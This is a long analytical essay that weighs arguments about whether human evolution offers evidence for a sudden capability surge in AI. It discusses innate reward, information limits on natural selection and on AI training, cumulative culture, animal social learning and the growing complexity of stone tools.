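An innate reward responds to a sign of something useful, so it can fail when the sign appears without the useful thing. A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial sign that produces a stronger response than the natural one. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, found that an oystercatcher would try to sit on a giant model egg rather than its own. In nature, preferring the larger egg did no harm because no real egg was that big. Sweets and pornography may affect people similarly, by exaggerating features that once signalled ripe fruit or a willing partner.

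Contraception separates reward from fitness at a later stage. The partner and the pleasure are real, but sex no longer leads to pregnancy. The missing pregnancy triggers no innate signal, because sex often didn't lead to pregnancy in ancestral conditions either. A person who already wanted a child may feel its absence keenly, because of the separate desire for children that Sotala describes. Someone who wants children less than they want sleep, travel or a career gets no comparable signal.

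Both kinds of separation become more common as people learn more, because knowledge lets them produce the sign artificially or remove the consequence. Byrnes's Ev had the same problem with the drives she designed. A commenter on Cannell's post argues that a goal that merely correlates with the intended one may or may not be good enough, depending on the two goals and on how powerful the learner becomes. This fits the human record, in which hunger and pain still protect most people but the link between sex and reproduction has become much weaker.

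### Whether innate reward counts as supervision

Innate reward corrects people throughout their lives, but selection, the outer loop, cannot revise that reward while they live. Innate reward is therefore better described as a lasting constraint than as supervision. It is like a thermostat that goes on correcting a room's temperature after the installer has left, but leaves the room cold if someone puts a lamp beside its sensor. The installer could come back and fix the problem, but selection can change innate reward only from one generation to the next.

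Pope's third condition for a repeat of the human surge, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is an inner optimizer that runs without any supervision or limits from the outer one. Evolution did not supervise human learning in the strict sense, but it did limit it through innate rewards, which still govern much of what people eat, fear and love. An AI could therefore have some built-in restraints and still resemble the human case. A reward model that developers train once and then leave alone would be much like an innate reward. Unlike selection, developers can replace it within weeks, but only if they notice that something has gone wrong.

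Culture can also correct people's behavior within a lifetime, through law, religion and advice. In a comment on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell describes culture as a newer layer that exploits, works with and controls a reward system that has changed little. Culture can strengthen the tie to fitness, as when a religion encourages large families, or weaken it, as when a religion requires its monks to be celibate. It cannot replace selection in keeping learning tied to fitness, because ideas can spread without helping anyone have children.

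### Factual questions that divide the four views

- **How much can selection and a lifetime of learning each store?** Pope's account needs learning to have produced far more useful information than selection could keep.
- **What set off the human surge?** Yudkowsky and Soares point to general problem-solving ability, Pope to the passing on of knowledge, and Byrnes to the combination of generating, selecting and accumulating ideas.
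- **How quickly can genes respond to learned behaviour?** A fast response would support Cannell's confidence that selection can restore a weakened link.
- **Do AI models keep what they learn while solving problems, and can groups of them build on it?** If they can, they may have the reserve of unused learning that Pope says modern AI lacks.
- **Can an AI tell its good ideas from its bad ones without an outside check?** Pope expects self-training to stall in most fields, while Byrnes thinks judgement can keep improving.
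- **Do trained motives survive when an AI discovers new options?** Cannell and Sotala take encouragement from the desires that people have kept, while Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes stress how differently people now satisfy them.

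## How many bits selection and a lifetime of learning can each store

Comparing selection and learning in bits is fairer than counting brain updates, as Pope does. A *bit* is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Specifying one of DNA's four letters takes two bits, so the three billion letters of the human genome could hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. But much of the sequence is there by chance, and comparing the speed of selection with that of learning depends on how quickly selection can add information to the rest. Proposed limits on that rate range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation.

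### What counts as genetic information

Imagine evolution starting again many times from the same population in the same conditions. Where a DNA letter made no difference to survival, luck would put different letters there in different runs. Where one letter was essential, it would be there every time. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use this contrast to define genetic information. If ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection and φ(u) is its probability without selection, the information in bits is

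D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u) / φ(u)]

At a site with two variants that would be equally likely without selection, D is 1 bit if selection makes one variant certain. It is 0.53 bits if selection raises that variant's probability to 90 per cent, and only 0.007 bits if selection raises it to 55 per cent.

Small biases like these add up when a trait depends on many genes. Hledík and his co-authors simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites affecting one trait. Selection was so weak that the better variant occupied each site only about two-thirds of the time, which comes to 0.088 bits per site. Together, the 1,000 sites held 88 bits, enough to move the trait far outside the range it would have without selection. A search for strongly selected letters would have missed nearly all of this information.

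### From a fraction of a bit to thousands

The lowest limits are based on how many young a species can produce. If two parents have 16 offspring and only two survive to breed, selection has picked one in eight, which amounts to three bits. Robert Worden argued in 1995 that even a whole species can gain no more than this in a generation, and typically gains a small fraction of a bit.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worried about a similar limit in 1957. *Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015) explains that a new gene variant can replace an old one only if carriers of the old one die or fail to breed. Haldane estimated that a typical replacement requires about 30 times the population size in such losses, spread over many generations. If selection removes a tenth of the population each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations. By Nelson's figures, this allows only about 3,300 adaptive differences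 between humans and chimpanzees, and he asks whether so few could explain how much the two species differ.

David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a population with mutation alone gains about one bit per generation, but one whose parents also recombine their genes can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome. For a genome of 100 million sites, that is on the order of 10,000 bits per generation. Recombination helps because it gives some offspring many good variants and others many bad ones, so one early death can remove many bad variants at once.

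Worden replied that MacKay's model is too unrealistic to apply to any actual organism because it simply adds up the contributions of separate genes to fitness. Genes do often depend on one another, which is a good reason not to expect real species to gain √G bits per generation, but it doesn't show that they are limited to one bit.

### The failed 25-megabyte ceiling

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information selection can maintain, as opposed to how fast it can add more. He argued that each harmful mutation eventually causes one death. A severe mutation kills its first carrier, while a mild one may spread to thousands before it kills any of them. Every useful DNA letter therefore needs about the same amount of selection to protect it from copying errors. Assuming that mammals have about one bit of selection per generation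 and one copying error per 100 million letters, he concluded that selection could maintain at most 100 million useful letters, or 25 megabytes.

He then wrote a simulation to check the result, and the two did not match. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information selection could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would therefore quadruple the limit instead of doubling it.

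According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, the likely mistake is overlooking that one death can remove more than one mutation, even if every mutation takes a death to remove. Suppose the average animal carries 10,000 harmful mutations. Chance alone makes individuals differ by about the square root of that number, or 100. If the half of the population with the most mutations fails to breed, the average falls by roughly 100 mutations in one generation. Mating then mixes the survivors' genes, which restores the differences between individuals and lets selection do the same again.

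Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to cite his calculation. He still thought it likely that species gain only a few bits per generation, partly because nobody observes them gaining thousands. But a gain spread thinly over thousands of sites would be very hard to detect.

The following year, Watkins derived the same inverse square mathematically in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. He imagines a prisoner who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. After many generations she releases them, and a friend catches one and reads its genome. The longest message she could send this way is the most information that selection can store in a genome. If u is the mutation rate per site, the maximum is on the order of 1/u² for flies that reproduce sexually. For asexual flies it is only on the order of log(N)/u, where N is the population size.

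Alice does best with very long genomes in which she biases each site only slightly. At one error per 100 million letters, 1/u² is 10¹⁶ bits, more than a million times what the human genome can hold. Watkins's model needs tens of millions of flies to reach that maximum, and it mixes genes more thoroughly than real mating does. But Hledík and colleagues similarly conclude that in smaller populations, the length of the genome or some other factor will probably limit storage before mutation does.

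### A bound that grows with the population

Hledík and his co-authors also prove a general limit on how fast information can accumulate. One can think of each child's parents as draws from the current population. Without selection every adult is equally likely to be drawn, and with selection the fitter adults are more likely. The *cost of selection*, C, measures in bits how much selection biases a single draw:

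C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

Here x_g is the proportion of the population with genotype g, and w_g is the fitness of that genotype relative to the average. If everyone is equally fit, C is zero. If half the population cannot breed and the other half has twice the average number of offspring, C is 1 bit.

A population of N individuals requires kN draws, where k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents. Each draw depends on the current population but not on the other draws, so their biases add up to kNC. Mutation and the shuffling of genes then work in the same way whether or not there is selection, so they can lose some of this information but cannot add to it. The gain in one generation is therefore at most

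ΔD ≤ kN × C

The older one-bit limits correspond roughly to C alone, and this bound is kN times as large. A population can approach this bound only when selection is weak. At the other extreme, if only the carriers of one new variant can breed, all the draws repeat the same choice, and the population gains only one bit for each bit of cost. Earlier calculations assumed strong selection and left out chance, so they produced much stricter limits.

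In a population of 10,000 with k = 2 and a variance in relative fitness of 0.1, a typical individual can expect about a third more or fewer offspring than average. For weak selection, C is approximately the variance divided by 2 ln 2, or 0.072. The bound is therefore 2 × 10,000 × 0.072, or about 1,440 bits per generation. If selection is not weak, C could be up to twice as large, which raises the bound to about 2,900 bits.

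The choice of limit makes a large difference over human evolution. Nelson estimates that the human and chimpanzee lines split between 4.5 and 13 million years ago. If they split 6 million years ago and a generation lasted 25 years, there have been 240,000 generations since. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 30 kilobytes to the human genome, less than the text of a short novel. At 1,440 bits per generation, it could have added 43 megabytes.

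Both numbers are upper bounds on how much information selection could have added if no selection were wasted, but much of it is. Some selection changes only how quickly a variant spreads, not whether it eventually takes over. Some is needed just to remove new harmful mutations, so selection can continue indefinitely without adding information. Selection can also reverse its earlier effects when conditions change. Hledík and his co-authors calculate that a cost of selection of only 0.03 would let selection specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, but they add that this probably did not happen.

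### The genomic bottleneck

Even a genome filled to capacity would be far too small to list the connections in a human brain. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits, so listing all 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the human genome. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome has easily enough room to list every connection between them.

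Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*, and it explains why the human genome contains wiring rules instead of a full wiring diagram. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability such rules could encode. They trained an ordinary neural network on a task, then trained a much smaller network to reproduce its connections. The small network took the labels of any two neurons as input and output the strength of the connection between them. They repeated both steps many times, then used the small network to build the large one and tested the large network before training it further.

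| Task | Size reduction | Correct before training (%) | Correct after ordinary training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94 | 98 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79 | 98 |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76 | 89 |

An untrained network built at random gets 10 per cent on these tasks. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed nearly perfect even when the small network was about 3,500 times smaller than the network it built.

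The compressed networks started with a large advantage but did not learn faster from there. On the photographs, they improved along the same curve as an ordinary network that had already reached the same level. Inherited ability also did not always help with a new task. A network built to recognize digits learned to recognize clothes slightly more slowly than a random one. But when Shuvaev and colleagues moved from photographs to pictures of house numbers, the compressed version helped as much as copying every connection would have.

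These results show that a short code can produce a capable network, but not that natural selection could find such a code. The researchers repeatedly used what the large network had learned to improve the small one, which they call biologically unrealistic.

The bottleneck also means that the size of a genetic change in bits is a poor guide to its effect. A change to one wiring rule might take only a few bits and alter billions of connections. Zador suspects that language and reason may have been fairly easy to add to the brain of an earlier mammal, because they appeared so recently. A low limit on genetic information therefore doesn't rule out a large improvement in human learning ability, although it would have made it much harder for selection to supply detailed knowledge of many new subjects.

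### What one person can learn

Estimates of how much a person learns in a lifetime also vary widely. Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi calculated in 2019 that an adult's knowledge of their native language takes up about 1.5 megabytes, or 12 million bits, nearly all of it for the meanings of words. Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, in long-term memory as a whole, based on experiments on how much people remembered of what they had read or seen.

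Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measure what people do rather than what they remember. They find that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, even in skilled activities such as fast typing. At this rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would produce about 530 megabytes by the age of 20.

| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Genetic gain over 240,000 generations at 1 bit each | 30 kilobytes |
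| One person's knowledge of a language | 1.5 megabytes |
| Genetic gain over 240,000 generations at 1,440 bits each | 43 megabytes |
| One adult's long-term memory | 125 megabytes |
| One person's behaviour up to the age of 20 | 530 megabytes |
| Maximum capacity of the human genome | 750 megabytes |
| Complete list of the connections in one brain | 460 terabytes |

These sizes are all in bits, but they measure different things. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate how many bits it would take to describe a finished skill, while Landauer estimates how much a person can still recognize or recall. A rate of behaviour doesn't measure storage, since someone can type out a document without remembering a word of it. The list of connections would record every accidental detail of one brain's wiring, including many that make no difference to what the person knows or can do.

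Multiplying one person's total by the number of people would also be wrong, because a million speakers of the same language know mostly the same words. Together they hold far less than a million times 1.5 megabytes of different information. The growth of human ability depends on how much each generation learns that nobody knew before, and none of these estimates measures that.

### Bits in AI training

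Developers know exactly how much feedback an AI model receives, so they can calculate a limit on how much it can learn more easily than biologists can for an animal. During pretraining, a language model gets a correction on every token. GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, and identifying one of them takes about 16 bits. As the model improves, it can guess most tokens from the context, so each one gives it less new information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates this at around 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

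Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward provides far less information. A model may write 10,000 tokens while working on a problem and then receive only a pass or fail for its answer. That result carries one bit if the model had an even chance of passing, and less otherwise. If the model passes 1 per cent of the time, the average is 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is an expected failure. On a task that takes a million tokens, the model receives at most a millionth of a bit per token.

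John Schulman and his colleagues explain in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) why a larger model does not escape this limit. In the usual method, called a *policy gradient*, the training software calculates the change to the weights that would make the model's attempt more likely, then multiplies it by a single number that reflects how good the result was. The direction of the change depends only on what the model wrote, so all the information about the reward is in that single number, however many weights change.

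They tested a consequence of this argument with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. If reinforcement learning provides very few bits, a tiny set should have enough room for them. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, so it received at most 320,000 bits. Training only the smallest set of extra weights, about 3 million numbers, worked as well as training the entire model. When they instead used large collections of worked examples, with a correction on every token, the small sets ran out of room and did worse than training the entire model.

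This is good evidence that reinforcement learning needs little storage, but it does not show how many of the 320,000 bits the model absorbed. Thinking Machines warns that the one-bit figure may apply only to policy gradients. A system that learned to predict its surroundings as it worked could get much more information from each attempt.

Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, though it should work very badly if only the number of bits mattered. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Millidge argues that it works because every bit of the reward concerns success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern the exact wording of some text. He points out that a model trained to predict every token of its own successful attempts receives vastly more bits but usually improves less than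 it does with reinforcement learning.

According to Millidge, so few bits are enough only because pretraining has already brought the model close to the required behaviour. Older systems that learned video games by reinforcement alone needed enormous amounts of practice, and nobody could teach a model English from scratch this way. Millidge calls his explanation speculative, but it fits both the successes and the failures of reinforcement learning.

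Natural selection is in some ways like reinforcement learning from scratch, because an animal's whole life affects the gene pool only through how many descendants and relatives it leaves. Selection partly makes up for this by testing huge numbers of animals at once. If Millidge is right, the few bits that selection stores may still be worth more on average than the bits in someone's memory, because they all concern survival and reproduction, while memory also holds things like song lyrics and the layout of a former school.

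### Which claims about speed survive

Pope's estimate that culture advances 100,000 times faster than selection depends almost entirely on the figures he chooses. If a person learns a billion bits, as Landauer estimates, and one bit in 10,000 becomes a lasting part of culture, culture gains 100,000 bits per generation from each lifetime. That is 100,000 times as much as selection gains at one bit per generation, but only about 70 times the 1,440-bit bound on selection in the worked case. If the 12 million bits of a language are a better measure of what a person learns, culture gains just 1,200 bits, slightly less than that bound. Comparisons with the bound are unfavorable to culture, since they set one person's contribution against the most that a population of 10,000 could gain genetically.

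A much safer, more modest claim is that selection could not have copied what people were learning into their genes fast enough to keep up. One child learns at least 4,000 times as many bits about her language as the genome of a population of 10,000 could gain in the same generation, even at the higher limit of 2,900 bits.

Only 450 generations have passed since the first farms, which is another good reason to doubt that selection built modern science and technology. At 1,440 bits per generation, selection could have added about 80 kilobytes in that time, a small fraction of what one person knows about a language. The bound grows with the population and is far less strict once there are millions of people. But a large population does not make a new variant spread quickly. A variant that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring takes over 900 generations to go from one copy in 10,000 to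 half of all copies. After 450 generations, it would still make up less than 1 per cent of copies. Selection could have changed the balance between already common variants much faster, and some of those changes may have affected how people learn.

None of these limits explains why stone tools changed so little for so long, since the toolmakers could presumably also learn millions of bits in a lifetime.

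## How cumulative culture works and what shows that it matters

Later generations could use what an early toolmaker learned only if somebody copied it from her. Copying is unreliable because a learner sees the teacher's movements and the finished tool but has to guess at the knowledge behind them. Skill therefore builds up only if a population gains improvements faster than it loses them through copying errors. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described in 1985 how this could happen, and researchers have since looked for the process in laboratories, in other species and in the archaeological record.

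### How improvements build up

Suppose a group makes fishing nets. Each learner picks someone whose nets hold well and tries to copy them. Most copies turn out a little worse than the original. Occasionally a learner misremembers a knot or tries a different fibre, and her net turns out better than the one she was copying. If the next learners copy her instead of the old expert, the group keeps the improvement and can build on it. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forwards but cannot slip back.

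People can improve a tool without understanding why the new version is better. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes laboratory experiments in which each participant in a chain modifies something, such as a paper aeroplane or a basket, and passes it on to the next. Designs can improve along the chain even if the participants are wrong about why they work, provided that people copy the successful ones.

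Learners do need some way to tell which designs work. According to *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, groups gradually approach the best solution when the results of each attempt are immediate and accurate, and improve more slowly when results are delayed or partly due to chance. A weak net breaks the day someone uses it, but a patient may recover whether or not the medicine worked. Feedback quality thus affects culture much as it affects the AI self-training that Pope and Byrnes disagree about.

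Many inventions also combine older ones. The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives the example of Papua's stone adze, a shaped head glued and bound to a wooden shaft, with a piece of softer wood between them to absorb shocks. Its makers may first have used the bindings for boats or nets. In *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* (Sterelny, 2023), he points out that once people have cord for snares, they can also try making bows, bags and fitted clothes. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Most pairs are useless, but a group that knows many techniques has many more possible inventions to try.

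Sterelny doubts that all this depends on exact copying. No two stones break in the same way, so nobody can make a handaxe by repeating a fixed series of blows. Similarly, a skilled tracker can interpret combinations of footprints she has never seen. Novices acquire such skills by practising where it is fairly safe to make mistakes, with tools, advice and examples from other people. Foragers may also recognize hundreds or even thousands of plants. One person could discover any single fact about these plants, but not all the facts in one lifetime.

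### Henrich's model of gains and losses

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used a mathematical model to ask when improvements outpace losses. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. The number α is how far the most common copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. The number β measures how much the copies vary. The average skill in the group, z̄, changes in each generation by

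Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many different copies, the best of which becomes the model for the next generation. The constant 0.577 comes from the distribution Henrich assumes for the copies, in which a few are much better than the rest.

If a group of arrow makers has an average skill of 20 points, with α = 8 and β = 1, the best of 4,000 learners should have about 28.3 points. Everyone copies her, and the average copy falls 7.4 points short, so the new average is 20.9. The best of 800 learners should have only 26.7 points, and after the same loss the new average is 19.3. About one copier in 3,000 surpasses the person she copied, which happens at least once in a typical generation of the larger group but only about once in four generations of the smaller one.

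An easier skill can survive the same fall in numbers:

| Skill, with β = 1 | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners | Learners needed to avoid a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to copy (α = 5) | +3.9 | +2.3 | about 80 |
| Harder to copy (α = 8) | +0.9 | −0.7 | about 1,700 |

Real learners don't all find and copy the best person. In some small societies, parents may teach their own children most of the crafts they know, although researchers disagree about how common this is. Henrich therefore has learners in his model copy the best person only part of the time and their parents otherwise. This slows both improvement and decline, but it doesn't change the number of learners needed to maintain a skill.

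The model may also explain the long plateau in stone tools. If skills become harder to copy as they become more complex, improvement should stop once losses cancel out gains. Toolmakers could then have been good learners, with a steady supply of clever individuals among them, and still have made much the same tools for a very long time.

### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich wanted to explain the unusual history of Tasmania, where people arrived on foot about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans came, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools and equipment, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

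Some of the difference seems to have come from losses. Seven thousand years ago, people at the Rocky Cape site left one bone tool for every three stone ones. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was one to 15, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. People had probably used some of them to sew warm clothes, which the Tasmanians no longer wore when Europeans met them. Fish bones disappeared from the island's archaeological sites about 3,800 years ago. Over the same period, stone tools became smaller and finer.

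The model predicts this mixture of improvement and loss when a population falls. Henrich estimates that about 800 Tasmanians were available to learn a typical skill, after leaving out children and older people and allowing for men and women doing different work. He assumes they had the same mental abilities as everyone else but too few people to learn from.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up some of their technology for good reasons. Grease on the skin may have protected them from the weather better than clothes did, and seals and seabirds may have been better sources of food than fish. Henrich replies that the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in an even colder place and hunted similar animals, but had fishing nets, sewn clothes, good canoes and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. If the climate made such things useless in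 Tasmania, they should have been useless in Tierra del Fuego too.

The comparison is good evidence against the climate explanation but weaker evidence that population size was the cause. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, but in Henrich's model doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β to the change in skill. Most of the difference would have to come from the Fuegians' contact with larger groups further north, whose baskets and clothing were very similar to theirs.

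Archaeologists also dispute what the Tasmanians lost. One of them, Bassett, suggests that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich asks why, in that case, the seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. He adds that it would be equally puzzling if people on an island rich in fish had never learned to catch any. He also doubts that skills disappeared by chance, for instance because the few people who had them died without teaching anyone. He thinks chance would have removed simple skills as well as complex ones, and that people would have reinvented the useful ones within a few thousand years.

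Later critics have little confidence that population size explains technological changes in Tasmania or elsewhere in the archaeological record. Henrich built his model to explain the Tasmanian losses and had no measurements of α or β for the skills involved, so the model's fit with the record isn't strong evidence that it is right. The laboratory studies test the idea more independently. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that culture is more likely to accumulate in larger groups, and in groups whose members are only partly connected. But a short task with volunteers cannot show that the same effect shaped an island's technology for thousands of years.

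### What apes and bees can learn from one another

If cumulative culture explains why humans became so capable, other animals should lack it or have much less of it. In the early 2000s, Tomasello and his colleagues gave a set of mental tests to 105 children, 106 adult chimpanzees and 32 adult orangutans. The children did better than the apes only in social learning, according to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*. This suggests that humans are especially good at learning from others, rather than more intelligent in every way. But because the study compared children with adult apes, it reveals little about how adult humans differ from adult apes.

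Researchers also disagree about what apes learn when they watch each other. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* distinguishes imitation, in which the learner copies the other animal's actions, from emulation, in which it tries to get the same result in its own way. Some researchers think apes never copy know-how. On their view, a chimpanzee that sees another cracking nuts may become interested in nuts and stones, but it works out the technique for itself. If so, apes could never acquire a skill that none of them could invent alone.

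van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave each group a box that released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open while putting the ball inside, and let it close. In three months, no chimpanzee succeeded. A theft later cost the researchers their recordings of hundreds of attempts, but regular checks of the boxes during those months had found no balls inside.

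The researchers then trained one female from each group and let the others watch her. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned to work the box, each after seeing at least nine successes. Van Leeuwen and colleagues estimate that a typical female who had seen ten would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as one who had seen none. But watching was often not enough, and one chimpanzee saw 406 successes without learning. The researchers leave open whether the chimpanzees that learned copied the actions or picked up something simpler, such as which objects mattered.

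*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in bumblebees. To reach a drop of sugar solution, a bee had to push a blue tab aside and then push a red one. Bees in three colonies without a trained demonstrator had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and none opened one. Training a demonstrator took about two days and worked only when the researchers temporarily put a reward under the blue tab. They then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for up to 13 hours, and five learned to open the box without ever receiving a reward for the first step.

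All five bees that succeeded had accompanied demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. The five paired with demonstrators that made two separate pushes all failed. Bridges and colleagues suggest that a bee following close behind a squeezing demonstrator ended up making the same movement without needing to imitate it deliberately.

The two experiments make it hard to argue that only humans can learn from others what they could not work out alone. They do not show animals building up a series of improvements, because people devised both solutions and taught them to the first animals. Three months is also a small part of a chimpanzee's life, so the chimpanzees might have worked out the solution alone given more time. The bee result is less open to this objection, because a bumblebee spends only about eight days on average as a forager.

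Some evidence suggests that other animals also make repeated improvements. Pairs of homing pigeons found efficient routes more quickly when researchers kept replacing one of the birds than when the pairs stayed the same. Bighorn sheep that people moved to places where earlier populations had died out did not migrate at first. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that over the following decades their migrations grew longer and they became better at reaching high pastures.

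A single pigeon might have found the same route without help, though, and animals can also change their behaviour because their surroundings have changed. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* describes a four-part test for cumulative culture: interaction between individuals must produce new variants, others must learn them socially, performance must improve, and the process must repeat over generations. Few animal examples meet all four requirements. The paper also notes that animals usually improve one kind of thing, such as a route, while many human inventions combine different physical effects, as the Papuan adze does.

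### Accumulation or open-endedness

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude from the animal evidence that neither cumulative change nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain why human culture has been so successful. They propose that human culture is distinctive because it is *open-ended*. The Conversation explains that animal cultures affect a few important activities, such as feeding and courtship, while human cultures cover an enormous and growing range, from clothing to storytelling.

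Their conclusion strengthens the objection to Pope that other animals also pass on some of what they learn, though he could reply that they pass on too little to matter. Open-endedness fits the human record better than accumulation alone, because people invented new kinds of activity as well as improving old ones. But open-endedness mainly describes how humans differ from other species, and doesn't explain what removed the limits those species still face.

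Later work has not settled how sharp the difference is. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* treats whether other primates have cumulative culture as a central and continuing debate. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* suggests that humans may differ mainly in how they copy, and in how often and how fast they experiment, invent and spread the results. Even a modest difference could have large effects, because in Henrich's model a group just above the threshold keeps improving its skills, while one just below it loses them.

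### When stone tools outgrew a single inventor

Nobody can watch early humans teaching each other, so archaeologists have to infer it from what they made. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, counted the steps needed to produce different kinds of stone tools. They compared the totals with tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, by inexperienced people, and by striking stones at random. A method much more complex than any of these would suggest that its makers had inherited earlier people's improvements. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

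| Period | Steps needed | Compared with tools made without cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | Within the same range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlapping or slightly above |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Often far above |

Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, possibly before Neanderthals and modern humans separated. Evidence of controlled fire, hearths and stone blades fixed to handles also dates from roughly this period, which supports the idea that technology was changing more broadly.

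Counting the steps it takes to make a tool tests for complexity more directly than some other methods do. *Complexity and technological evolution* criticizes a study that counted important discoveries in fields such as chemistry, and another that traced inventions to earlier ones, because neither shows that technology became more complex. A tool that takes more steps to make isn't necessarily better, but it is usually harder to learn to make.

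The date of the increase is much less certain than the increase itself. Six hundred thousand years ago is the boundary between two broad periods, and some complex methods are older. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* describes Victoria West cores, stones from about 900,000 years ago that toolmakers prepared in a planned sequence to strike off large flakes of a standard form. It also lists barbed bone points from 800,000 years ago. Skills that left behind only wood, hide or plant fibre could be older still, because these materials seldom survive.

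The comparison tools could also make the date too early. An inventive toolmaker might have spent decades improving her technique, unlike the inexperienced people in an experiment. If one person could have reached eight or nine steps without inheriting any of them, a slight rise above the comparison range would not be evidence of cumulative culture. Eighteen steps would be much harder to explain this way. So there is good evidence that stone tools eventually went beyond what one person could invent, but 600,000 years ago is only a rough estimate of when.

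Even a rough date makes the surge hard to explain by cumulative culture alone. Six hundred thousand years is about 22,000 generations, and people lived without farming for 98 per cent of that time. If culture began to accumulate that early, something kept its gains small for hundreds of thousands of years, or something later made them much larger. Small, scattered populations could have limited the gains, as Henrich's model allows, but so could limits on language, memory or the ability to plan.

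## Which change set off the human surge

The change that started human culture accumulating may not be the one that later made its gains so large. There are five main candidates. Each generation may have become able to pass more of its knowledge to the next, as Pope assumes. People may have become better at reasoning, and so invented more. Language may have let them share knowledge that they could not demonstrate. Their groups may have grown or come into closer contact, as in Henrich's model. Or culture may have become an evolutionary search itself, in which the ideas that people copy most become more common, as successful genes do.

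These causes lead to different expectations:

| Possible cause | What archaeologists should find | What other species should lack | What could change AI suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider channel between generations | Signs of longer training before tools become complex | Room to pass on a growing stock of knowledge | A way to keep learning that AI now discards |
| Better reasoning | New tools soon after brains improve, even in small groups | Flexible reasoning about causes | A modest gain in reasoning that crosses a threshold |
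| Language | Gains in many skills at once | Open-ended language | A much better way for AIs to exchange knowledge |
| Larger, connected populations | Gains when numbers or contacts grow, losses when they shrink | Large networks that share skills | A rapid rise in the number of AIs working together |
| Culture as a second search | Branching traditions, including useless and harmful ones | Traditions that keep producing new variants | Methods that spread and improve among AIs |

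### A wider channel or a lucky discovery

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's claim that death wiped out nearly everything earlier animals had learned. Many animals teach their young or let them learn by watching. Mothers affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave behind dams that later generations use. Natural selection has repeatedly produced ways to pass on information outside the genes, so Kulveit finds it odd that a huge gain from doing so would have gone unused until humans appeared.

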